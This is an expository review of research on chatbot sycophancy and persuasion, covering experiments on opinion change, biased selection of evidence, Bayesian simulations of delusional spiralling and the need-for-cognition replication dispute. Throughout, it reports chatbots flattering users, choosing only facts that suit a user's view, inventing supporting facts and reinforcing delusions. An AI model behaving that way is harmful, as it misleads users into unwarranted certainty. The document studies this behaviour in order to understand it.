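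Spoken conversations offer some independent evidence. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version of the chatbot had no assigned position, and the other two were told to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far. None was told to persuade. A control group recorded their own views aloud, to account for the effect of stating an opinion.

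Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then classified the 452 transcripts by whether they contained evidence, meaning facts, examples or talking points that the user had not mentioned, and sycophancy, meaning a pattern of reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. On a test set, its labels matched a human coder's about 92% of the time. In the table, a negative change is a move towards "not far enough".

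| Chatbot's position | Change in opinion compared with control | Conversations with evidence | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 87.4% |
| None assigned | −0.37 | 73% | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 86.9% |

All three changes are statistically significant, and the largest came from the chatbot that offered evidence most often. Enthusiastic praise for the user's insight appeared in 94% to 99% of conversations in every group, so it is unlikely to explain why one chatbot persuaded more than another.

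Evidence alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The "too far" chatbot offered evidence more often than the chatbot with no position, but shifted opinion by about the same amount in the opposite direction. It also addressed the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it, while the "not far enough" chatbot did so for 82.7%. New facts may persuade less when they don't address a person's reasons. Frantzi and colleagues add that good arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer.

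The "not far enough" chatbot mostly moved people who disagreed with it. The researchers' estimates imply that a person three points to the "too far" side of the centre moved by about 1.7 points, and a person three points to the "not far enough" side by about 0.2. Some people in the second group had little room left to move on the scale. Still, the group barely moved, even though the chatbot gave them agreement, praise and plenty of evidence. The experiment did not measure certainty, which might have risen more.

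### Testing the null result on sycophancy

Frantzi and colleagues also found that sycophancy did not predict people's opinions after the chat, once they adjusted for the chatbot's position and people's initial opinions. The estimated difference between sycophantic and other conversations was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25. Sycophancy did predict how much people felt the chatbot agreed with them, how good the conversation made them feel, and how persuasive they found it.

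This looks like the split between influence and appeal that Rathje and colleagues found, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with an effect of sycophancy as large as the 0.37 opinion shift from the chatbot with no assigned position.

The imprecision comes from having too few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. If the three groups were about equal in size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and about three of those were with the chatbot that had no position. The researchers acknowledge that such high rates of sycophancy could mean that it was nearly universal or that their definition did not separate sycophantic conversations from others.

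The estimate of −0.05 is also an average, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out, as in Sun and Wang's experiment. The researchers also ran a better test, checking whether the effect depended on people's initial opinions. If sycophancy reinforced those opinions, its effect would become more positive with each additional point towards "too far" in a person's initial opinion. The estimated change per point was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.09.

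For two people who start six points apart, the central estimate is that sycophancy brought them about 0.8 points closer together. At the upper end of the interval, it would have pushed them only about 0.3 points further apart. This is stronger evidence against reinforcement than the better-known figure, although both come from the same 40 or so conversations.

Nobody assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic conversations, so the two kinds may have differed in other ways. For example, a chatbot might soften its replies when a user is stubborn. If stubborn users also change their minds less, sycophancy would look less persuasive than it is. Frantzi and colleagues therefore treat these results as descriptive.

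The association between sycophancy and people's feelings shows only that there was enough variation to detect large effects. Sycophancy predicted a difference of 2.65 points in how much people felt the chatbot agreed with them, several times the size of any shift in opinion in the experiment. Part of that association is also nearly true by definition, because most people would say a chatbot agreed with them if it never really challenged them.

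The experiments also define sycophancy differently. In the spoken conversations, a chatbot could argue throughout to someone who believed the opposite that feminism had not gone far enough, and still count as sycophantic if it softened every objection. In the quarrel experiments, the agreeing assistant took the user's side. The spoken conversations therefore tested an accommodating manner more than agreement itself, and they give some reason to doubt that such a manner changes opinions much.

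People found the three chatbots about equally persuasive, although one had shifted opinion more than twice as far as the others. A developer who asked users whether a reply had influenced them could therefore miss most of the difference.

### What assistants told to persuade can add

The largest experiments on facts in conversation used chatbots instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for election candidates. These chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they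 persuaded much less when the researchers stopped them from using any.

Being a machine does not seem to make a persuader much more effective. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared persuasion by language models and by people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a great deal between studies, so how researchers set up a model probably matters more than whether the persuader is a model.

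Facts seem likely to matter in agreeing conversations too. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests this, and the same models supply the facts whether they agree or disagree with the user. But the effect may be smaller when they agree. Someone who opposes a policy may never have looked for the evidence in its favour, so a chatbot can tell them a lot that is new, whereas supporters have often heard the best facts on their side already. An agreeing assistant may therefore add little to their position, and mainly make them surer of it.

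Edwards and Smith's results suggest that an opponent is more likely than a supporter to question a doubtful statistic. Accuracy is therefore a particular concern when assistants agree with users. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. If that also happens when a model tries to support a user, the false claims will reach someone less likely to check them.

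Personal quarrels are harder to compare with politics. An assistant that discusses immigration can draw on public statistics, but almost everything it knows about the Christmas visit comes from the man. It can give him few new facts beyond general ones, such as how often couples tell relatives about an early pregnancy, but it can also select from what he has told it. If it repeats that he asked his siblings to keep the secret but omits that he was a guest in his sister-in-law's home, the evidence is one-sided even though he already knew all of it. Neither the political experiments nor the election experiments show how much that kind of selection persuades.

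### Reasons and compliments in everyday replies

Experimenters often give chatbots unusual instructions, so it helps to know what ordinary replies contain. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between AI-generated users and five language models, starting from popular posts on four Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. The models had explicit instructions to be persuasive in some conversations and only minimal instructions in the rest. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, to look for 40 persuasive techniques in 7,657 replies from the conversations with minimal instructions.

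Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of these replies and encouragement in 19.6%. Compliments were not among the six most common techniques, so they appeared in at most 19.6%. The pattern hardly changed with how the simulated user responded, but it did change with the topic. In conversations about mental health, encouragement rose to 53.1% of replies, and compliments were also much more common.

People who answered the same Reddit posts appealed to logic in 22.6% of their comments, and relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. Part of this difference could come from length, since a long reply has room for more techniques than a short comment. But users may well see an assistant as objective if it usually gives reasons and rarely seems to pressure them.

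The low rate of compliments is compatible with the praise found in nearly all the spoken conversations, because an assistant can spend most of its words on reasons and still praise almost everyone it talks to. The two studies also used different categories and counted different things. If each reply had a 19.6% chance of containing encouragement, independently of the others, then 83% of conversations with eight replies would contain it at least once.

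The audit does not show how many of the reasons favoured the user, since a logical appeal might support someone's plan or explain why it will fail. It also does not show how much evidence the reasons contained, because the researchers counted evidence-based persuasion as a separate technique. Their categories were so broad that all but three of the 7,657 replies counted as containing some form of persuasion. Even so, the figures suggest that removing compliments would leave most of an ordinary reply in place. The change would be larger in conversations about distress, and perhaps in those about family quarrels.

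### Whether users weigh facts or count them

A reply full of facts can persuade in several ways. Users may weigh how relevant each fact is and how much it supports the conclusion. They may notice only that there are many facts, as the students with nothing at stake did in the 1984 exam experiment. Or they may treat the facts as a cue that the source is an expert.

Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that gave none. All three explanations predict that the chatbots with facts would persuade more, and that denser conversations would be more persuasive, as was found. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of facts and their relevance independently. For instance, an agreeing chatbot could give supporters of gun control three facts about how gun laws affect deaths, and give some of them another six facts that are true but irrelevant,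 about how factories make guns.

| Facts in the reply | If users weigh facts | If users count facts |
|---|---|---|
| Three relevant | Some effect | Some effect |
| Nine relevant | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Three relevant, six irrelevant | No more than three relevant facts | As much as nine relevant facts |

Only the last row distinguishes weighing the facts from counting them. Users who judge expertise by the amount of detail would behave much like those who count, so researchers should also ask users how expert the chatbot seemed. They could then tell some users that the chatbot had copied its facts from a list without understanding them. That should make the chatbot seem less expert without changing how relevant the facts are.

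The persuasiveness of inaccurate claims doesn't prove that people count claims instead of weighing them, because someone who weighs a false claim and believes it will also change their mind. In a ten-minute chat, a person can often judge whether a statistic would support a conclusion if it were true, but has no quick way of telling whether it is true. Relevance is therefore a fairer test of whether people are thinking than accuracy, which mostly tests what they already know.

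Both processes may occur in the same conversation. A user might think hard about the first two facts, find them convincing, and then treat the next seven as confirmation that the case is strong. Shortening the reply would reduce the effect of the last seven but do little about the first two, which could be true and relevant but chosen only because they suit the user.

Measuring opinions again after a delay could also help distinguish the two. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that, a month later, people who had weighed an assistant's facts would have kept more of their change in opinion than people who had only been impressed by the number of facts.

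## Why careful reasoning does not cancel selected evidence

Opinions that people form by weighing arguments, the central route, should last longer than those they form from cues, but they are not necessarily safer. A careful reader mostly weighs the arguments a reply contains. If an assistant has picked them because they suit the reader's view, each one may hold up to scrutiny and the reader can still end up much too sure.

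### Four true facts

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An assistant gives him four true facts that support this view, such as the running times of recent hits. He considers each fact carefully and correctly judges that it is twice as likely to be true if films are getting longer than if they are not. By Bayes' rule, each fact doubles his odds if the facts are independent of one another. His odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%.

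He has judged every fact correctly but ignored how the assistant chose them. His 96% is right if the assistant picked four relevant facts at random and all four supported him. But if the assistant looked for support and would have found four such facts whether or not films were getting longer, he was as likely to hear them if his view was false as if it was true. The odds then stay at 1.5, and his confidence should stay at 60%.

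Yudkowsky (2007) makes this point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener's probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

The same coin can represent the facts about films, with heads meaning a fact that supports the user. The table shows what the user should believe after hearing four supporting facts, depending on how the assistant chose them.

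| How the assistant chose the four facts | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Took four at random, and all four supported him | 16 | 96% |
| Picked four supporting facts from ten facts | 2.2 | 77% |
| Picked four supporting facts from twenty facts | 1.06 | 61% |
| Reported every supporting fact among ten, and found only four | 0.25 | 27% |

Four favourable facts are weaker evidence when the assistant has more facts to choose from, and on most popular subjects it has far more than twenty. In the last row, the user should become less sure, because the other six facts must count against him. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky writes that a listener's estimate should rise while a one-sided speaker keeps producing points, then drop sharply when the speaker stops, because there are no more points to come.

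Thinking harder about the four facts would not help this user. He would confirm that they are true and relevant, and stay at 96%. To correct his belief, he needs either the missing facts or information about how the assistant chose the four.

The man who announced the pregnancy at Christmas has another problem, because most of the facts in the assistant's reply came from his own message. If he already considered them when he formed his opinion, they should not change it now, even if the assistant repeated them without bias. Counting them twice would make him more confident without new evidence.

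### People who know that something is missing

A perfect reasoner who knew how a source chose its facts would correct for that selection. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do this. Participants in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule, had to answer questions about it correctly before starting, and could earn more by being accurate.

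In one round, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, which brings the estimate down to 110. Participants' average estimate was 119. In a control group, the computer displayed 70 in place of each missing number, and the average estimate was 110.

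The average of 119 does not show how differently participants responded. About half answered consistently across rounds, and 87% of these either made exactly the right correction or ignored the missing numbers entirely.

Lack of effort explains little of this neglect. Participants who took longer ignored the missing numbers only slightly less. If the extra time caused that improvement, going from complete neglect to the right answer would take about four more minutes per estimate, and participants spent 48 seconds on average. When Enke made the arithmetic harder, participants worked longer and neglected the missing numbers more. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help either. In the abstract of a talk, *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect*, Enke (2017) had already attributed such neglect to "deliberate and confidently executed calculations".

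A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer did not show did reduce the neglect by about half, so many participants had probably not thought of those numbers at all. Users of an assistant have a harder task, because nobody tells them the selection rule or how many facts are missing.

### Guessing a rule from chosen examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. Their imaginary user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis, h, a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot then gives her a new example, d₁, which comes from one of two places:

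- Impartial chatbot: d₁ is a random draw from p(d | true process)
- Sycophantic chatbot: d₁ is a random draw from p(d | h*)

She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she updates in the same way in both cases (∝ means "is proportional to"):

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Repeating this with the impartial chatbot brings her closer to the truth, but with the sycophantic one it is circular, because that chatbot produced the example as if her hypothesis were true. Batista and Griffiths prove that a sycophantic reply leaves the average belief, taken over users and examples, at p(h | d₀), its value before the reply. Each individual user nevertheless becomes more and more certain of the hypothesis she stated.

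Suppose 100 users each believe there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer. In the model, the probability that people state a view equals their belief in it, so 60 say that films are getting longer and 40 say that they are not. After enough examples, each group is almost certain of the view it stated. The average belief is still 60%, and nobody has learned anything about films. Whether the average stays the same depends on how people choose which view to state. If all 100 stated the view they thought more likely, they would all become almost certain that films are getting longer.

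Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Their 557 participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Each participant used one of five versions:

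- **Confirming:** gave sequences that fitted both the participant's rule and the true one, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2".
- **Disconfirming:** gave sequences that fitted the true rule but broke the participant's, such as 2-8-14.
- **Random:** gave sequences from a prepared list of random even numbers.
- **Default:** had no instructions about which sequences to give.
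- **Agreeable:** had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically, but none about sequences.

The table shows the results for four of them. Among participants who used the agreeable version, 11.8% found the rule.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
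| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants' confidence differed by a large and statistically reliable amount between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, and between the default and random ones. Participants also found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the default chatbot, but the difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance.

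Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots had equivalent effects. Their test counted discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default chatbot's rate, so it shows only that the two rates were not very far apart. Dropout may also have affected the confidence figures, since 16% of participants with random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those with confirming ones.

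Participants who used the confirming chatbot became only slightly more confident. Most of the gap between the groups arose because the other participants saw sequences that broke their rule and became much less sure. In this experiment, then, selection mainly prevented the drop in confidence that ordinary examples would have caused.

The choice of examples can explain this without flattery. The instructions for the confirming and disconfirming chatbots differed in which examples to give, and every example obeyed the true rule. Reasoning carefully about those examples could make a participant more confident in the wrong answer. If the numbers went no higher than 20, there would be 8 sequences of three even numbers rising by two and 1,000 sequences of any three even numbers. A participant who thought the chatbot was picking at random would be right to treat 8-10-12 as 125 times as likely under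 the narrow rule, even though that rule was wrong.

The researchers controlled the sequences more tightly than the wording around them, so the confirming chatbot may also have sounded more encouraging. But the result fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which agreeing and disagreeable chatbots produced different attitudes only when they supplied facts.

### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

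Some people have become convinced of bizarre ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) call this delusional spiralling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they use simulations to test whether it could happen to someone who reasons without error.

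In their example, a user is wondering whether vaccines are safe and starts at 50%. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two views, with a probability equal to her belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. Some of the time it is impartial and picks at random. The rest of the time it is sycophantic and says whatever best supports the view she has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary.
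4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 for a user who believes the chatbot is impartial, so she reaches that point once she has heard 12 more facts against vaccines than for them.

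They then made two changes that might protect the user. One limited the chatbot to true facts. The other made her aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along. In the table, the baseline is a chatbot that is always impartial.

| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Spirals increase with sycophancy, up to half of all conversations | Much rarer, but above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
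| Reports only true facts | Rarer than with invented facts, but above the baseline even at 10% | Rarer than for the unaware user, but above the baseline from 20% |

A chatbot can mislead a user by selecting which true facts to report. An impartial chatbot reports a fact against vaccines 40% of the time. If the user says she thinks vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot with two facts to choose from can report one against vaccines unless both favour them, so she hears one 64% of the time. With ten facts, she would hear one more than 99% of the time.

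A user who knows about sycophancy can also be misled, because an impartial chatbot will sometimes agree with her several times in a row by chance. She soon notices a chatbot that always agrees, but moderate sycophancy is harder to spot. Spirals become less common once 60% or more of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic. For this user, a chatbot that selects true facts causes more spirals than one that invents facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

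Her risk is small, though. If she starts at 50% and has correct assumptions about the source, Bayesian updating can make her 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she initially thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small rates matter when there are many users, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But the most dramatic result, spirals in half of all conversations, requires a user who reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that nobody selected or invented the facts.

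A second important assumption is that what the user says affects what she hears next. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her view. Unaware users spiralled less often with this chatbot at every level, because an early mistake no longer led the chatbot to supply more support for it.

The model also assumes that the user treats each fact as new and independent, and that she gets no information from outside the conversation, such as from a newspaper or a doctor. A source that did not depend on her opinion would break the loop if she gave it enough weight.

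### From ideal reasoners to real users

The simulated user who knows about sycophancy uses that knowledge well, but many people probably would not. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer selected numbers, yet many made their estimates as if there had been no selection. The model may therefore overestimate how much awareness helps, which would fit the finding that sycophancy warnings barely changed users' judgments, if at all. Enke's more successful hint directed participants' attention to the missing evidence itself.

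Real users could also be less vulnerable than the simulated ones. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may discount an agreeable chatbot's advice, much as buyers discount advertisements. The moderating effect of their ordinary chatbot was larger among people who used AI at least weekly. Perhaps these regular users had learned to discount the agreement, although they may differ from other people in many ways.

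People's updating also departs from Bayes' rule. In an image-judging experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their judgments most when an AI recommendation contradicted an extreme first judgment. They changed them least when it confirmed an extreme judgment or when their first judgment was intermediate. Bayes' rule can explain why confirmation has little effect on someone who is already sure, since doubling the odds takes a person from 96% to only 98%. But the same doubling would take someone from 60% to 75%, so the small changes from intermediate judgments are harder to explain. A user who leans mildly towards a view may gain less certainty from each supporting fact than the models assume.

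Records of real conversations provide some support for the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the chat logs of users with delusions, in which 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots did not influence users.

That comparison does not show how the chatbots influenced users. Many of the delusions were about the chatbot being sentient, and it has few independent facts to select on that subject. It could have encouraged those users by agreeing, praising their insight or describing its own supposed feelings. The models of Chandra and colleagues and of Batista and Griffiths show that selected evidence is enough to produce overconfidence, but users can also become overconfident in other ways, such as by adopting the chatbot's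 verdict or trusting their own earlier thoughts more.

Researchers could test whether people account for selection by giving two groups the same four supporting facts. They would tell one group that the assistant picked the facts at random, and the other that it looked only for support. If people account for selection, the first group should become much surer than the second. If both groups become equally sure, and weak facts persuade neither, then people are weighing the facts but ignoring how the assistant chose them.

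## Need for cognition and who is moved by what

The average results in Enke's experiment hid large differences between people, and users who read an agreeing reply may differ just as much. The elaboration likelihood model connects such differences to need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. According to the model, people high in this trait should respond mainly to the reasons in a reply, and people low in it mainly to surface cues. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 1983 experiment that later researchers had trouble reproducing.

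### What the scale asks

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the 34-statement need for cognition scale in 1982. People rate how well each statement describes them, for instance that they prefer complex problems to simple ones. Some statements express a dislike of thinking, for instance that it is not their idea of fun. Researchers reverse the answers to these before averaging, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 2 counts as a 4.

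*The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (Cacioppo, Petty and Kao, 1984) introduced a short form of the scale with 18 statements. Researchers who are short of time use even fewer. In Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues' *Many Labs 3* (2016), participants averaged 3.22 on a six-statement version, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so 4.0 would be well above average there. No fixed score counts as high, so researchers either compare the highest and lowest scorers in their own sample or treat the trait as a matter of degree.

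The scale measures how much people enjoy thinking hard, not how well they do it. A gifted accountant may avoid hard thinking outside work, and someone who reasons slowly may love puzzles. In the model, need for cognition affects motivation to think, whereas intelligence affects ability.

Need for cognition also differs from open-mindedness. Psychologists use the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. A keen debater can enjoy thinking but do it only to defend his own side. This difference matters a great deal for users of an agreeable assistant, because the need for cognition scale measures how much people like to think, not whether they use that thinking to question their views or defend them.

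Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, found that people who scored high in need for cognition were more likely to think about a message and elaborate on it. But according to *Need for Cognition*, an encyclopedia entry, low scorers can think as much and as well as high scorers when a situation strongly calls for thought, and high scorers may not bother when it calls for little.

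### Predictions for an agreeing reply

If the man who announced the pregnancy at Christmas scores high on need for cognition, then under the model his confidence should depend mainly on how good the assistant's reasons are. A reminder that he asked his siblings to keep the secret should raise it, while the remark that Christmas is a happy time should do little. If he scores low, the two reasons should raise his confidence about equally, and being called thoughtful, a friendly voice and a long reply should raise it more than they would for a high scorer.

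A family quarrel may be a poor place to look for this difference, though, because the user cares about the answer and so has a reason to think it through whatever his need for cognition score. The trait should matter more for questions of middling importance, such as whether to send a slightly sharp email, which some people would think over and others would not.

The man also wants the conclusion to be true, unlike students reading about a new exam. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people rated good arguments about eight political topics above bad ones, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. High and low scorers may therefore respond more similarly to arguments they welcome than the model predicts, even if the high scorers think harder.

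### The 1983 experiment and its replication

Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the need for cognition scale. Each student read strong or weak arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam at their own university, then rated the arguments and how persuaded they were. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher than the weak ones, but the difference was larger among high scorers.

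The published statistics imply a sample of about 114 students. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, low scorers rated the strong arguments about 1.5 standard deviations above the weak ones, and high scorers about 3.3. Both effects are very large for social psychology, so even the students who disliked thinking could easily tell the strong arguments from the weak ones.

Macmillan's textbook figure *Need for Cognition* presents the result as evidence that people who like to think deeply "are more persuadable through the central route." This can mislead, because weak arguments should persuade such people less. Other researchers, including Stephen Smith and Petty in 1996, also found that people who scored high in need for cognition were more sensitive to argument quality, in texts on subjects such as raising tuition fees and taking vitamin K.

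In the autumn of 2014, researchers at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada repeated the 1983 experiment for *Many Labs 3* and collected usable data from 2,365 students. Strong arguments again got higher ratings than weak ones, but only by about 0.37 standard deviations. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to this gap.

Ebersole and colleagues could rule out several explanations for the missing effect:

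- **Continuous scores:** the 1983 researchers had used only the top and bottom thirds, but restricting the new data in the same way did not bring the effect back.
- **Fatigue:** students did the tasks in random order, and the position of the exam task made no reliable difference.
- **Inattention:** 37% of participants failed a check on whether they had read some instructions, but failing it did not reliably change this effect.
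- **Place and time:** results varied no more between the sites than chance would produce, and did not depend on the week of the semester.

The shorter scale is a more plausible explanation, because a few statements measure a trait less consistently than many do. Its reliability was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the full scale, where 1 would mean that the statements agreed perfectly. A drop of that size should reduce the share of variation the effect explains by only about a quarter, but the share fell from 17% to almost nothing.

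Another possible explanation is that students no longer saw much difference between the strong and weak arguments, so even those who thought hard would have had little to respond to. Ebersole and colleagues checked whether need for cognition mattered more at sites where students distinguished the two sets better, and found that it tended to matter less. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the sites differed no more than would be expected by chance, so comparing them couldn't show what would happen with arguments that were further apart in strength.

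Another problem is that the main outcome, an average of five questions about the article, measured the students' opinion of the arguments and not directly their support for the exam. Someone can recognise a well-made case without changing their mind. Similarly, a user's rating of how well argued an assistant's reply is would be closer to a measure of the reply's appeal than of its influence.

### The dispute over the materials

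Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the replication's methods had limitations that could have been predicted from earlier research. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then tested some of these by comparing the *Many Labs 3* procedure with a revised one. In 2017 they reported that need for cognition changed the effect of argument quality with the revised procedure but not with the *Many Labs 3* one. If they are right, the replication failed because of its altered materials and methods.

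The replicators then reran Luttrell's comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). With the revised procedure, people who scored high in need for cognition again responded more to argument quality than low scorers did, but the effect was much smaller than in Luttrell's study. The replicators could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135).

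The table presents the published results in a common form. It shows how much larger the gap between strong and weak arguments was for people well above average in need for cognition than for people well below. The 1983 row compares the top and bottom thirds. The other rows compare people one standard deviation above and below average, who are about as far apart. All the conversions are approximate and assume that half the participants read strong arguments.

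| Experiment | Participants | Extra argument gap for high scorers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | about 114 | 1.8 |
| *Many Labs 3* | 2,365 | None detected; at most about 0.2 |
| Revised procedure, nine-site rerun | part of 1,219 | 0.6 (interval 0.3 to 0.95) |

The fairer test of Luttrell's explanation compares the two procedures within the same rerun, and its result was inconclusive. It could easily have missed a real difference, because comparing two interactions takes far more participants than detecting one. The last two rows seem to favour Luttrell's explanation, since even the lowest plausible value for the revised procedure is above the highest one for *Many Labs 3*. But those two results come from different years and partly different places, and students in *Many Labs 3* did the exam task in the middle of a half-hour session of unrelated tasks.

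Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that a replication is unlikely to advance theory if its result is open to several interpretations, and that replicators should test those interpretations. They are especially concerned about measures that work differently in a new sample. These concerns are reasonable for the first round, where a short scale and a weak contrast between arguments both made the result harder to interpret. By the second round, both sides had done much of what Wegener and Fabrigar ask for. Ebersole and colleagues even recommend Luttrell's procedure for future work, provided the samples are large.

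Someone who looks up the dispute may find only part of it. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 3* as the only replication of the 1983 study and records the outcome as "mixed".

Need for cognition therefore probably makes people more sensitive to argument quality, but much less than originally reported, and the effect can disappear under conditions that nobody has fully identified. An effect of 0.6 is still large enough to matter on average, but too small to tell which individual users will be persuaded by arguments and which by praise.

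### What studies of AI users have measured

Early research on AI and need for cognition studied people's tendency to accept AI advice too readily. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave people suggestions from an AI system and tried several ways of making them think first, such as having them decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they only saw an explanation with each one. Those with a high need for cognition benefited more on average, so prompts to think may be least useful to the people who need them most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions.

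The system in that experiment offered answers to problems rather than endorsing opinions people already held. Users who accept a wrong suggestion may be saving effort, and a prompt to think can interrupt that, but someone who accepts "You're not in the wrong" may already have thought a great deal.

Experiments with chatbots have also examined other characteristics that are easy to confuse with need for cognition. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement had a stronger effect on people with positive attitudes towards AI. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI and skill in using it, which is different from enjoying thinking. Those who rated themselves higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it when deciding on the flood barrier's budget. They may have been used to acting on AI advice, or they may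 have overrated their own knowledge.

Other characteristics of the audience can matter even more. In Moore, Cooper and colleagues' *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts about them. The first target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts it received favoured a different proposal. OpenAI's o3 model excelled when it was given this target's information and preferences from the start, but did no better than chance when it had to find them out for itself.

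The researchers then replaced the program with people. o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, but the advantage was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues attribute persuaders' success partly to traits of the targets, such as how cooperative and how susceptible to rhetoric they were. The program, by contrast, resembles an extreme version of the central route, in which only relevant information has any effect. Even the highest scorers on the need for cognition scale are also influenced by other things.

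None of these results shows how need for cognition changes a person's response to being agreed with. The prediction about reasons and praise comes from studies of messages about exams, tuition fees and vitamins. Those messages argued for something new and did not praise the reader's conduct.

### Why thoughtful users might be more affected

People who enjoy thinking may be better at resisting flattery, but they could also be easier for an agreeing assistant to persuade, because someone who has thought more about an issue has more ideas for the assistant to confirm.

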